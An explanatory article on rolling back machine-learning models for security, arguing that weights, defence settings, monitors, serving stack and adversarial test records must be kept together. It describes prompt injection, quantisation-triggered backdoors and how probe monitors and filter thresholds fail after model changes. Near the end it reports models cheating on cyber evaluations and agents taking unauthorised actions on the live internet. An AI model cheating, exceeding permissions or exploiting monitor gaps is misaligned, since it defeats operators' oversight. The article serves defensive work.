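# Rolling back machine-learning models for security: keeping weights, adversarial test results and defence settings together

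## What does it mean to roll back a machine-learning model for security reasons?

Rolling back a machine-learning model means replacing the version in service with an earlier one. The practice comes from ordinary software, where engineers return to the last working release when a new one crashes. Operators sometimes roll back a machine-learning model for security reasons, either because the new version proves easier to trick than the old one or because an intruder may have altered it. The operator hopes to regain the earlier version's resistance to attack, or robustness.

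Whether a rollback works depends on more than the model, because a system's robustness comes partly from training and partly from the filters, instructions and permissions around the model. An operator can know how robust an earlier version was only if someone tested it with attacks and kept the results. A security rollback therefore involves records of the model's files, its defence settings and its test results. Detailed public accounts of such rollbacks are scarce, and much of the advice on them comes from ordinary software.

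### The path of one request

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical system that sorts customer support tickets and uses backend tools to look up accounts. A customer might write to such a system that the shop has charged her twice.

Her message first reaches a gateway, which checks who is sending it and applies a rate limit, a cap on the number of requests per minute. It then goes through an input filter, often a small model that scores how likely the text is to be an attack and blocks anything above a threshold. A higher threshold blocks fewer honest customers but lets more attacks through. One common attack is prompt injection, in which somebody plants text that leads the model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of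 the operator's.

The software next joins the message to the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions (for instance, that refunds above a certain sum need a human's approval), and passes the combined text to the model. A trained model consists of an architecture, which fixes the order of the calculations, and weights, the learned numbers used in them. Developers save the weights repeatedly during and after training, and each saved state is a checkpoint. Several checkpoints may share a product name, so "the March model" may refer to more than one. To run a checkpoint, the operator also needs a serving stack, which consists of the software, the hardware settings and the numerical precision of the calculations. Some operators round the weights to fewer digits to save memory, and the same checkpoint can then produce slightly different outputs on two stacks.

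The model may produce a reply or a tool call, such as a query to the billing system for the customer's recent payments. Software outside the model checks this call against the tool permissions, which list the actions the system may take and for whom. The Australian Signals Directorate scenario describes a failure at this step. An attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component, the system keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions instead of checking each request afresh, and the attacker reaches account-management functions and later billing and refunds. The model's weights don't change during the attack. Finally, an output filter examines the reply before the customer sees it, and monitors record the exchange.

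The defence configuration is everything outside the weights that limits misuse or attack: the system prompt, the filters and their thresholds, the monitors, the tool permissions and the rate limits. A bundle is one fixed combination of weights, defence configuration and serving stack, deployed as a unit, and it is what both customers and attackers interact with.

Operators track versions in a model registry, a catalogue of checkpoints that usually records their origin and approval status. To check that an archived file is unchanged, they compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A matching hash shows that the file is intact, but not how well the model resists attack. Measuring that resistance requires an adversarial test, in which testers choose inputs to make the system fail. Testers usually summarise the results as the attack success rate, the share of attempts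 that succeed. For example, 12 successes in 400 attempts give a rate of 3 per cent. The rate applies only to the bundle tested and the attacks tried. A test record contains the result and details of what they tested, how, with which tools and when.

### When an operator goes back

Most rollbacks happen because a new version is slow, gives worse answers or brings the service down, not because of an attack. The cause of such a fault does not change while engineers deal with it. If version 7 exhausts the servers' memory and version 6 did not, version 6 will very probably run today as it did last week, and the operator can tell from the error rate within minutes whether the rollback has worked.

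A security rollback may be a response to a person, who can notice the change and adapt. An attacker who has spent weeks on version 7 can try the same inputs on version 6, and may have kept others from when version 6 was in service. The operator also has more trouble telling whether the rollback has worked. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker acts through a trusted purchasing agent to change contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate. A month of normal logs from version 6 is therefore good evidence that the model functioned, but does little to show that it withstood attack, because there may have been no attack or nobody may have noticed one. This contrast with other rollbacks is based on reasoning about adversaries and on invented scenarios, not on a count of real incidents.

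What the operator needs to restore depends on what went wrong. The simplest case is a regression, where a new release resists attack less well than the one it replaced, perhaps because developers trained it further for an unrelated purpose. The old weights are then the obvious choice to restore, provided that someone has run the same tests on both versions.

Poisoned or tampered weights are harder to roll back. Poisoning means that an attacker has added malicious data to the training set, and tampering means that somebody has altered the finished file. After tampering, the operator can use a hash from the day of release to identify a clean copy. A hash can't reveal poisoning, because the developer computes it after the model has trained on the malicious data. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from one of Europe's official standards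 bodies, warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. The previous checkpoint may have learned from the same data, so the operator has to return to one trained before that data entered the training set, which can be several releases back.

A third occasion for rollback is the discovery of a new attack on an unchanged system. The older version may share the weakness, and its test record cannot include an attack that nobody knew about at the time. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which gives worked examples for an earlier edition of the standard, says that restoring a good state may not be possible and that developers may have to train a new model that addresses the attack.

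The fault may also lie entirely outside the model. For example, attacks may begin to succeed after an engineer raises a filter's threshold to avoid blocking legitimate customers, or shortens the system prompt. The operator then needs to roll back only the defence configuration. Restoring last month's weights while leaving the new configuration in place would lose any improvements in the newer model without fixing the vulnerability.

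Operators can also respond without rolling back the model. They can fix forward, which means releasing a newer version that repairs the fault. They can tighten the defences around the current weights, for example by lowering a filter's threshold or removing a tool. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mean this kind of measure, with no change of model version, when they advise operators to "roll back autonomy and access" after failures. Or operators can withdraw all or part of the service, as in the ETSI guide's example of a chatbot that falls back on pre-scripted messages while its operator looks for a replacement model.

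### What official guidance asks for

The most direct official advice on rollback is the US National Security Agency's (NSA's) *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024), issued jointly with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is advisory. CISA's announcement, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, encourages organisations that run externally developed AI systems to apply it where it fits. It does not cover companies that only use a system someone else deploys.

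The agencies give thorough advice on versioning. They want operators to make hashes and encrypted copies of every release of the model and the system, archive them in a tamper-proof place, and keep code and "artifacts" under version control with restricted access. Their examples of artifacts are models, parameters, configurations, data and tests. "Tests" is ambiguous, but in a list of things to keep beside source code it most naturally means the scripts that run a test, so an operator could follow the advice exactly without keeping any test results.

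The NSA and its partners advise operators to prepare for automated rollbacks, with a human in the loop as a failsafe, so that they can quickly return to the "last known good state" if an update causes problems or somebody compromises the system. "Good" means something different in these two cases.

The guidance also says operators should test a model for robustness after any modification, using methods that include adversarial testing, and run a full evaluation, including security tests, before redeploying a "new/different version". Read literally, this covers a return to an older version, so the old model needs a full evaluation before it goes back into service. Yet the guidance also recommends that rollback be quick and automated. The agencies do not discuss this conflict, but an operator can satisfy both recommendations only by completing the evaluation in advance and having a record of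 it that still applies at the time of the rollback.

The ETSI standard is more formal. ETSI adopted it in December 2025 and set 30 September 2026 as the date by which national standards bodies had to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standard of their own. In ETSI's drafting language "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and for rollback the difference matters. The provisions that bear on it are these:

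| Provision | Addressed to | Force | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.1-2 | Developers, data custodians, system operators | shall | Have processes and tools to track, authenticate, version and secure AI assets |
| 5.2.1-3 | System operators | shall | Adapt disaster recovery plans to attacks aimed at AI systems |
| 5.2.1-3.1 | System operators | should | Ensure that they can restore a known good state |
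| 5.2.2-5 | Developers, system operators | shall | Create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan |
| 5.2.3-3 | Developers, system operators | shall | Re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use |
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Developers | shall | Release hashes for model components that they make available to others |
| 5.2.4-3 | Developers | should | Keep a log of changes to system prompts and other model configuration |
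| 5.4.1-2 | Developers | should | Treat a major system update as a new model version and repeat security testing |

An operator must therefore have and test a recovery plan, but the ability to return to a known good state is only recommended. A log of changes to system prompts is also only recommended, although without one nobody can tell what the defence configuration was on the day of a given test. The requirements for the model's files are stricter than those for the settings around them, though ETSI does require developers and operators to reconsider threats whenever they introduce or change a configuration option.

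Neither retesting provision fits a rollback well. The duty to re-run evaluations covers released models that an operator intends to use, which on a plain reading includes an old version about to be restored. But it appears among the supply-chain rules, next to provisions on poorly documented components, and it doesn't specify which attacks to test against or how recent the evaluation must be. The recommendation on major updates may not apply, because returning to last month's version is not clearly an update.

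The ETSI guide gives examples of what to back up so that a known good state can be restored. A company that offers a large language model as a platform should keep model versions, weight files, fine-tuning checkpoints, system configurations and training datasets. A company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model should keep its system prompts, prompt templates, reference data and the access details for the model provider's interface. Neither list includes test results. The second also omits weights because the chatbot company does not hold them, so it can restore its old defences but depends on the provider for the old model.

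Newer documents add to the 2024 guidance but do not appear to replace it. The guidance on AI agents, which NSA (2026) announced on 30 April 2026, still lists the 2024 text as a further resource, so the agencies had evidently not withdrawn it by then. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the US standards institute NIST wrote with the NSA and CISA in October, deals mainly with incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents.

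### "Known good"

This advice depends on the phrase "known good", which the 2024 guidance does not define. The ETSI standard also leaves it out of its defined terms, though they include "system prompt", "guardrails" and "adversarial attack". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend versioning and rollback so that operators can return to "known-good agent behaviours" when a system becomes unpredictable, but they don't define the phrase either. Behaviour is closer to what matters than a set of files, but operators can only know it by testing. The same agencies write that current methods of evaluating agents may be sensitive to small changes in wording and capture real conditions only in part.

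The ETSI guide comes closest to defining a security rollback, in an example about fraud detection. After a poisoning attack, staff work by hand until they can restore "a tested model checkpoint with reliable detection and adversarial robustness". This makes testing and resistance to attack conditions for restoring the model, but the guide does not specify which attacks the testers should have tried, what attack success rate is low enough, or which filters were running during the tests. In another example, a small developer of an openly available model rolls back to an earlier checkpoint from its registry and runs automated tests on the outputs before redeploying. The guide does not indicate whether those tests include attacks.

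Suppose a model version ran for six weeks without an outage, its files still match their hashes, and it passed its adversarial test in the spring. Yesterday somebody published an attack that succeeds against it in four attempts out of ten. The wording of the 2024 guidance would still allow an operator to restore this version as the "last known good state". The version might even count as a "tested model checkpoint" with adversarial robustness, if a pass in the spring is enough.

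## Why is it not enough to restore the old weights?

An operator who has chosen a known good version still has to decide which parts of it to restore. The weights are the obvious part because the model registry lists them. The system prompt, filters, monitors and serving stack are often kept in other files and systems, and engineers may have changed them to suit the newer model. If the operator restores only the weights, the old model runs with defences built for the newer one, and perhaps nobody has tested that combination.

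### Two models and two filters

The figures in this example are invented. In a test, 8 per cent of attacks would succeed against an old model, A, on its own, and its filter stops 90 per cent of those. The attack success rate of the whole system is the model's own rate multiplied by the share that the filter misses, which is 0.08 × 0.10, or 0.8 per cent. The operator later replaces A with model B, against which only 2 per cent of attacks would succeed. Because B is more resistant, the operator relaxes the filter so that it blocks fewer honest customers, and it now stops only half of the attacks that would succeed. The new system's rate is 0.02 × 0.50, or 1 per cent.

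Then B develops a fault, and engineers restore A's weights but do not change the filter. The rate becomes 0.08 × 0.50, or 4 per cent. That is five times the rate in A's test record and four times the rate in B's.

| | Strict filter (stops 90%) | Relaxed filter (stops 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model A (yields to 8%) | 0.8%, tested | 4%, never tested |
| New model B (yields to 2%) | 0.2%, never tested | 1%, tested |

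The same problem can occur in ordinary software. In 2012, engineers at the trading firm Knight Capital made a fault worse by removing new code while a setting meant for that code was still switched on. In the table, running B behind the strict filter is a better option than any rollback. It would let through only 0.2 per cent, but it would block more honest customers.

The calculation assumes that each filter's catch rate is the same for both models, which may be wrong in either direction. If A is vulnerable to crude attacks that even a relaxed filter recognises, the true figure is below 4 per cent. But the restored system would match A's old 0.8 per cent only if the relaxed filter stopped 90 per cent of the attacks that beat A, as the strict one did.

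An input filter checks only the customer's message, so it gives the same result whichever model is in use. If every attack that beats B also beats A, the 1 per cent of attempts that get past the relaxed filter and beat B would also beat A, so at least 1 per cent of attempts would succeed against the restored system. If the filter or monitor checks something the model produces, its catch rate may also be lower for A than for B.

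### System prompts and other settings tuned to a model

System prompts tend to collect lines that operators added to correct a flaw in one particular model. An older model might need a reminder that text inside a customer's email is not an instruction, and an operator might delete the reminder once a newer model no longer needs it. If the operator later restores only the old weights, the older model will run without that reminder.

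Anthropic has described how closely it fits such settings to its models. Its coding assistant, Claude Code, surrounds the company's Claude models with a system prompt, tools and rules about how much of a conversation to keep. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, the company's engineers write that each model behaves slightly differently and that they spend time before each release adjusting the surrounding software to it. They were explaining why users had complained for weeks that Claude was getting worse. They traced the complaints to three changes, all of them outside the weights:

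| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected | Effect that Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Slightly lower intelligence and much less delay in internal tests |
| Earlier reasoning cleared from sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices; no figure |
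| A line in the system prompt limiting the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | A 3% drop on one evaluation, for both Opus models |

Anthropic made the first change because long reasoning made the program appear frozen, and reversed it when users said they preferred better answers. Since then the default effort has differed by model, with Opus 4.7 starting higher than all the others. An operator whose setting differs by model has to change it along with the weights.

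The second change was meant to clear the old reasoning once, when a user came back to an idle session. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again at every later turn, so the model continued without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code review and several kinds of test missed the bug, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

The third change is the closest to a defence configuration, because it altered the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so engineers added a line that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and final replies at 100, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss. They found the problem only after the complaints, when they removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed the 3 per cent drop on both Opus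 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. An operator who had responded to the complaints by going back to Opus 4.6 with the same prompt would therefore have kept the fault. Because the line did similar harm to both models, the case does not show that a prompt can suit one model and fail with another.

Anthropic says the problem did not affect its API, through which customers call the same models directly. This supports its account that the fault lay in the surrounding software. Some outside evidence of the symptoms comes from an audit by Stella Laurenzo, described by InfoQ (2026). Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first. InfoQ adds that Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit.

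These faults reduced quality, and nobody reported that attacks had become easier. They show that a system's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed. Robustness could change in the same way, but that is an inference. Anthropic's remedies are relevant to rollback. The company now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the Claude Code system prompt, and it has told its developers to apply model-specific changes only to the intended model. If an operator's software ties a prompt line to a model in this way, rolling back to a different model also removes that line.

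### Filters and their thresholds

A text filter depends less on the weights than a system prompt does. Duan (2026) notes in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that such filters are easier to reuse across models because they work on prompts and outputs rather than the model's internal state. But the operator's choice of threshold still depends on how often the model behind the filter fails.

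Suppose, again with invented figures, that an output filter catches 90 per cent of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. The old model produces 1,000 unsafe replies in every 100,000, so the filter raises 900 correct alarms and 990 false ones, and nearly half of its alarms are right. A newer model produces only 100 unsafe replies in every 100,000. The same filter then raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, and only about one alarm in twelve is right. Customers complain about blocked replies, and an engineer relaxes the threshold. That is sensible for the newer model, but it leaves the filter badly set if the old weights are restored.

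The wording of replies also matters. Operators set an output filter's threshold using its scores for the current model's replies. An older model may word its harmful answers differently, at greater length or with more caveats, and the same filter may give them lower scores. The size of this effect between two versions of one model would have to be measured for each filter. Several researchers have now made such measurements for monitors that read a model's internals.

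### Monitors that read a model's activations

As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations and estimates, for instance, whether a request is harmful. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned factor, adds up the products and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. The factors work only while each activation represents roughly what it did when the probe was trained, and further training of the model can change that.

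Probes are already part of real defence configurations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research at Google DeepMind that led to the public versions of Gemini using probes to detect requests for help with cyber attacks. Probes add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. The researchers trained their probes on activations from a middle layer of the monitored model, then chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted error on a separate set of examples. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack.

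Kramár and colleagues also tested a version with two thresholds. The system accepts requests that score below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper one as attacks, and sends those in between to a full language model to classify. With about 8 per cent of requests going to the language model, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone. Both thresholds are set on the scale of scores that one set of weights produces. If a restored model's scores run lower on that scale, the system will accept attacks that should have gone to the language model. This last point is an inference, since they did not test a change of model.

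Duan trained probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, froze the probes, then altered the models in twelve common ways and measured how well the probes still worked. The four tasks were detecting harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. With six layers and five training runs for each probe, this gave 2,520 completed comparisons.

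His measure was AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen prompt that deserves an alarm higher than a randomly chosen one that does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Before the full run, he set two criteria for failure, a fall of at least 0.05 and a final value below 0.70, the level below which he considered a probe unusable. The alterations included quantisation, which rounds a model's numbers to fewer digits; LoRA, which trains a model further with little compute by learning a small correction to its weights; and QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantised model.

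| Change to the model | Comparisons | Median change in AUC | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate from the weights | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
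| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Even this light further training therefore damaged many probes, while rounding hardly affected them. The damage varied by task, with AUC falling by 0.05 or more in 57 per cent of comparisons for probes for personal information, but in only 8 per cent for probes for requests that a model should refuse. AUC can also understate the loss. The median probe for harmful requests lost only 0.024 of AUC, but it caught 10 percentage points fewer harmful prompts when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless ones.

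Duan moved probes from an original model to an altered one, whereas a rollback usually moves them the other way. If an operator retrained the monitor for model B, as a careful operator would at each release, restoring only the weights of model A leaves A with a monitor trained for a different model. If the operator never updated the monitor, the rollback puts it back with the weights it was made for, and it should work better than it did on B.

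The failure would also be hard to notice. Two versions trained from the same base usually have layers of the same size, so the probe keeps producing scores, and only a test will reveal that the scores are wrong. If the layer sizes differed, the probe could not run, and somebody would notice.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found much less damage. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to the developer's own chat version of the model and to a version that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 reasoning model. He trained and tested the probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, contain alarming words.

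He treated each prompt's activations as a point in space and measured the direction from the average harmless point to the average harmful one. This direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors. Yet the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set of prompts that he had not used for training. If the points formed two round clouds and rotation were the only cause of loss, a probe would keep a fraction of the separation between the clouds equal to the cosine of the angle, which is 87 per cent at 30 degrees. On the DeepSeek versions the probes kept 88 to 98 per cent, and for every model this was more than the cosine of the angle. A likely reason is that a probe responds only to movement along its own direction, and part of the rotation was perpendicular to it.

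The two results conflict less than they seem to. The most stable of Duan's four probes was the one he trained on XSTest, the same dataset Tsatsos used. A probe that separates harmful requests from harmless ones that sound harmful may be more stable under retraining than a probe for personal information.

Tsatsos's good AUC figures also don't reflect the choice of threshold, because AUC measures only whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. He ran the probes at their default threshold on benign prompts that sound dangerous. They flagged 29 to 42 per cent of these prompts on the base models and 38 to 68 per cent on the DeepSeek versions. With only the weights changed, the same probe and threshold would have blocked many more harmless requests. The scores drifted upwards in that experiment, but if they had drifted downwards, the same threshold would have missed more attacks.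 An operator who restores old weights under a newer monitor cannot tell which way the scores will drift without running a test.

Operators can repair a monitor after the weights change. When Duan trained new probes on the altered models, the probes recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost performance, so the information was still present in the activations and had only moved. He also tried a method that needs no labels, which runs the same prompts through both versions of the model and learns a map from the new activations back to the old ones. In a smaller trial, this repaired all 111 of the frozen probes that needed it. During a rollback, an operator who has kept the old monitor file with the old weights needs neither method.

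Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to remove the dependence altogether. They first moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two unrelated models whose layers match in size and number, and the probes did no better than chance. Their method, developed at Qualcomm, describes each input by how far its activations lie from those of several hundred fixed example prompts. These distances are comparable across models even when the raw activations are not.

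On two sets of safety prompts, probes of this kind reached AUCs of 0.949 and 0.875 on the models they were trained on, and 0.864 and 0.836 after transfer to other models in the same group. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which is outside that group, they fell to 0.575 and 0.669, although the 0.575 is very uncertain because the newer models gave few unsafe answers to learn from. On general-knowledge questions, a probe moved from a Llama model with 1 billion weights to one with 70 billion worked almost as well as one trained on the larger model, but a probe moved the other way performed near chance. A rollback often goes from a more capable model to a less capable one, so this is a reason for caution about reusing the new model's monitor, though two successive releases differ far less than those two Llama models.

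All three comparisons used open models and measured how well a probe sorts prompts. None counted how many attacks succeed against a restored system. Even on the right weights, a probe misses some attacks. The one that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 42 per cent of the attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

### Numerical precision

In Duan's table, quantisation appears to do little harm to a monitor's ability to read the model. The table does not measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

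A model produces text one token at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. When the model might or might not refuse a request, a token that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer may be almost equally likely. Rounding the weights shifts all the probabilities slightly, which can be enough to change which of the two the model produces. The rest of the reply tends to continue the refusal or answer that this token began.

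Quantisation can make a model less safe or safer. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), earlier work found that quantisation generally reduces safety, but that compression has sometimes strengthened refusals, and that moderate rounding to 4 bits has sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness. An operator therefore cannot correct an old test result by applying a fixed penalty for quantisation.

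*Jagged Robustness* (2026) tested one small model, Qwen3-4B, on 426 harmful requests. The model complied with 35.92 per cent of them at 16 bits per weight and 44.13 per cent at 4 bits. The researchers then searched for a 20-token string that would make the 4-bit version in particular comply when added to a request. Compliance at 4 bits rose only a little, to 46.24 per cent, but at 16 bits it fell to 32.63 per cent, because the full-precision model more often treated the odd string as a warning sign. The gap between the two versions of the same model grew from about 8 percentage points to nearly 14.

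The size of the gap depends heavily on how compliance is measured. Those figures come from a judge model trained to recognise compliance. With a cruder judge, which only looks for refusal phrases, the 4-bit model's compliance was 80 per cent and the gap was 35 points. The direction is the same with both judges, but one small model is weak evidence for any general figure.

Suppose testers ran model A at 16 bits in the spring, and the operator has since moved its servers to 4 bits. If the operator restores A's weights on those servers, the system will still be called A but will refuse requests at a different rate. The label "4 bits" does not fully describe the difference either. *Q-resafe* (2025) distinguishes quantisation alone from quantisation combined with fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on useful examples from fine-tuning on harmful ones.

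An attacker can exploit the difference. *Jagged Robustness* also describes poisoned models that behave well at full precision and become harmful only after quantisation. Such a model would pass a test at 16 bits, and the hash of its original file would match. To identify what the testers ran, an operator needs a hash that covers the whole combination.

### The same weights on a faulty serving stack

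The clearest public case of a serving stack changing a model's behaviour is from August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. On 25 August, engineers deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API. A feature meant to speed up text generation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some people who asked questions in English got answers with a few Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors.

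Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes Anthropic's status notice. According to the notice, an update to the serving software degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August, and engineers had rolled back the update for that model. The fault lasted longer on Sonnet 4, until 2 September. Customers who used the same models through other companies' cloud platforms did not see the fault, which is good evidence that the weights were not the cause.

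Restoring an older model would not have fixed this fault. Opus 4, the predecessor of Opus 4.1, ran on the same servers and also produced stray characters. An operator who blamed the newest weights and restored the previous ones might have concluded that both models were bad. Rolling back the serving stack fixed the problem without any change to the weights.

A second fault, from the same week, began with numerical precision. Anthropic's models calculate next-token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler for the TPUs converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token sometimes disagreed, and that token dropped out of consideration. Engineers had found the symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed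 a deeper fault in the method for selecting the most probable tokens, which began to affect Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably other models. The engineers rolled back Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and Opus 3 on 12 September. They also rolled back Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they could not reproduce the fault there.

The behaviour that testers recorded can depend on a small patch in the serving stack without anyone knowing it. An operator who restores the old weights and system prompt but keeps the current serving code would lose that patch, and possibly the tested behaviour with it.

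The third fault meant that the same model name could refer to differently configured systems. From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent 0.8 per cent of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. A routine change to how it distributed traffic increased the share, which peaked at 16 per cent in one hour on 31 August. Because follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, some customers had a faulty version of Sonnet 4 for a whole conversation while others were unaffected.

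Like the Claude Code changes, these faults affected quality, and Anthropic did not report any effect on resistance to attack. They got past its usual checks, which include benchmarks, safety evaluations and a trial release to a small group of users, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the benchmark scores barely changed. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use, because a model that passes its tests elsewhere may still reach customers through a misconfigured server.

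## What does an old adversarial test result prove about a model today?

Suppose the shop's support system passed an adversarial test in April, when testers made 300 attempts and none succeeded. In October an engineer wants to put that version back into service and finds the April result in a folder. The figure depends on much more than the model:

*attack success rate = f(weights, defence configuration, serving stack, attack set, attacker's budget, grader, random seed, date)*

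The attack set is the inputs and methods the testers tried. The attacker's budget covers the number of attempts, the time spent and the level of access to the model. The grader is the person, rule or other model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. A random seed is the starting number for the random choices a model makes when it picks each token. The date shows which attacks the testers could have known about, but has no effect by itself.

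| Item | What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the checkpoint | The operator may restore a different checkpoint with the same product name |
| Defence configuration | Prompts, filters, thresholds, monitors and permissions, and which of them were off | Nobody can tell whether the model resisted an attack or a filter stopped it |
| Serving stack | Software, hardware, precision and settings such as reasoning effort | A change in the software looks like a change in the model |
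| Attack set | The files themselves and their version | A pass may only mean that the attacks were easy |
| Attacker's budget | Attempts, hours, computing and access | A low rate may mean that the testers gave up early |
| Grader | The rule or model used, its version and its instructions | Two rates may differ only because two graders disagree |
| Random seed | Seeds and the number of repeats | Engineers can't reproduce a failure, and a lucky run looks like robustness |
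| Date | The day of the test, not of the write-up | Nobody can tell which attacks are newer than the result |

The record also needs the raw counts, because "0 per cent" could mean 0 of 10 or 0 of 300, and 0 of 300 is much stronger evidence.

### Tools and graders

Developers of attack software have long known that its version matters. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes an open-source IBM library that runs standard attacks on machine-learning models, mainly image classifiers. The developers raise the library's major version number when a change breaks existing code, the minor number when they add functions without breaking it, and the patch number when they fix bugs. They write that users can get consistent benchmark results by keeping the major and minor numbers constant, and they ask researchers to report both.

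The developers therefore don't guarantee that a score from version 1.0 will match one from version 1.1, even though the same test script runs on both. Their rule leaves out the patch number, but a bug fix could make an attack stronger, so it is sensible to record the major, minor and patch numbers.

The definition of a score matters as much as the software. One of the library's metrics, empirical robustness, is the average size of the change an attack had to make to an input, relative to the size of the input. The average covers only the inputs on which the attack succeeded. If an attack fools one model on 5 images out of 100 and another on 95, the two models get the same score as long as the changes were equally large, so an operator who kept only that score could not tell which model was fooled more often.

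A language model's test result depends on who or what judges whether a reply counts as compliance. If testers had used the phrase-matching judge from the *Jagged Robustness* experiment in April and the trained judge in October, the 4-bit model in that experiment would have appeared almost twice as safe in October, even though the model had not changed.

Agents, which act through tools over many steps, make grading harder still. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber security evaluations. AISI counts any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to reach the task's goal as cheating, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in about one in eight tests. A grader that only checks whether the model obtained the secret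 file will count a successful cheat as a success, while one that reads the whole transcript may not. The record therefore needs to include the scoring rule as well as the grader's name.

### One name, two checkpoints

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The model could not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment.

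AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it finishes The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The paper adds that later versions of a model can change AISI's estimates without any new release. Both checkpoints are called Claude Mythos Preview, so a record that gives only that name could refer to either.

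Other small discrepancies are harder to explain. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones as 2 of 10, while AISI's later post gives 3 of 10. The same article reports that Mythos Preview passed 68.6 per cent of expert-level tasks, while AISI's first post about the model gives 73 per cent. AISI may have repeated some runs, changed the set of tasks, regraded the transcripts or used another checkpoint, and a full test record would show which.

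Pooling models under one figure loses even more information. AISI also ran one cyber security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs (8 per cent) an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. But 17 of the 19 actions AISI found came from a single model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the pooled rate doesn't describe any of the models well.

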